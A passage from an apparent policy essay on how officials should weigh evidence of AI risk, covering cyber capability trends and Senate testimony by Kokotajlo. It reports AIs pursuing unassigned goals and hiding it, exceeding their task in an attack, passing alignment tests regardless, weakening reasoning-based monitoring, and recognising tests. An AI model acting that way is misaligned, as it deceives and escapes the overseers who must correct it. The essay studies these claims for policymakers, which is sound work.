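The argument is strongest when governments are slower than the technology. Suppose a government takes two years to pass a law and set up a regulator. If cyber time horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months, they would be about 34 times as long by the time the regulator opened. AISI has already had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It spent five months building its hardest range, and the Astra models solved it the first time they were tested. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to last much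 longer.

Rapid growth in a capability doesn't prove that it is dangerous, because plenty of technologies improve quickly without threatening anybody. The improvement also needs a plausible way to cause harm. Cyberattacks meet that condition, since there is evidence that the skill exists, that people have misused it and that safeguards have failed, although the eventual scale of the damage is uncertain.

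How much further evidence an official should demand depends on the harm a measure would do if it proved unnecessary. Safety tests, incident reporting and emergency plans would do relatively little, and the first two would also produce evidence about the missing premises. A halt to AI development would do far more harm, so it needs a stronger case. But an official cannot reasonably insist on seeing an irreversible harm first, so evidence that safeguards are failing against increasingly serious attacks would have to be enough.

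### What expert warnings add

Experts can make claims about the premises that a capability chart leaves out. The 2023 extinction statement does not do this, because it gives only the conclusion. A much more informative example is Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. In a five-minute talk, he made several claims that an official could examine separately:

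| Claim | Missing premise | Support he offered |
|---|---|---|
| AIs sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them, and hide it | Models act harmfully on their own | In the Hugging Face attack, the AIs knew they were exceeding their task |
| Developers may wrongly think they have solved such problems | Safeguards fail | Those AIs had apparently done reasonably well in alignment tests |
| Reading models' reasoning will become less useful for monitoring | Safeguards fail | A downward trend, for which he gave no figures |
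| Companies may automate AI research, leaving humans dependent on AI explanations | Harm is hard to reverse | His personal estimate of about 50% by the end of 2028, and an OpenAI researcher's account of already depending on models |

The first two claims draw on an actual incident, so investigators can check them. Painter told the same subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). But investigators have limited access. Kokotajlo said that there had been several such incidents and that METR could investigate only one, with six days on the premises. His last two claims depend much more on his judgement, and officials have to decide how far to trust it.

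Kokotajlo also said that models increasingly recognise tests, so their behaviour in tests will soon provide almost no evidence of how they will act in new situations. That is probably too strong. A model that recognises a safety test may behave well because of it, which makes good behaviour less reassuring. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. An official should therefore give more weight to a failed safety test than to a passed one.
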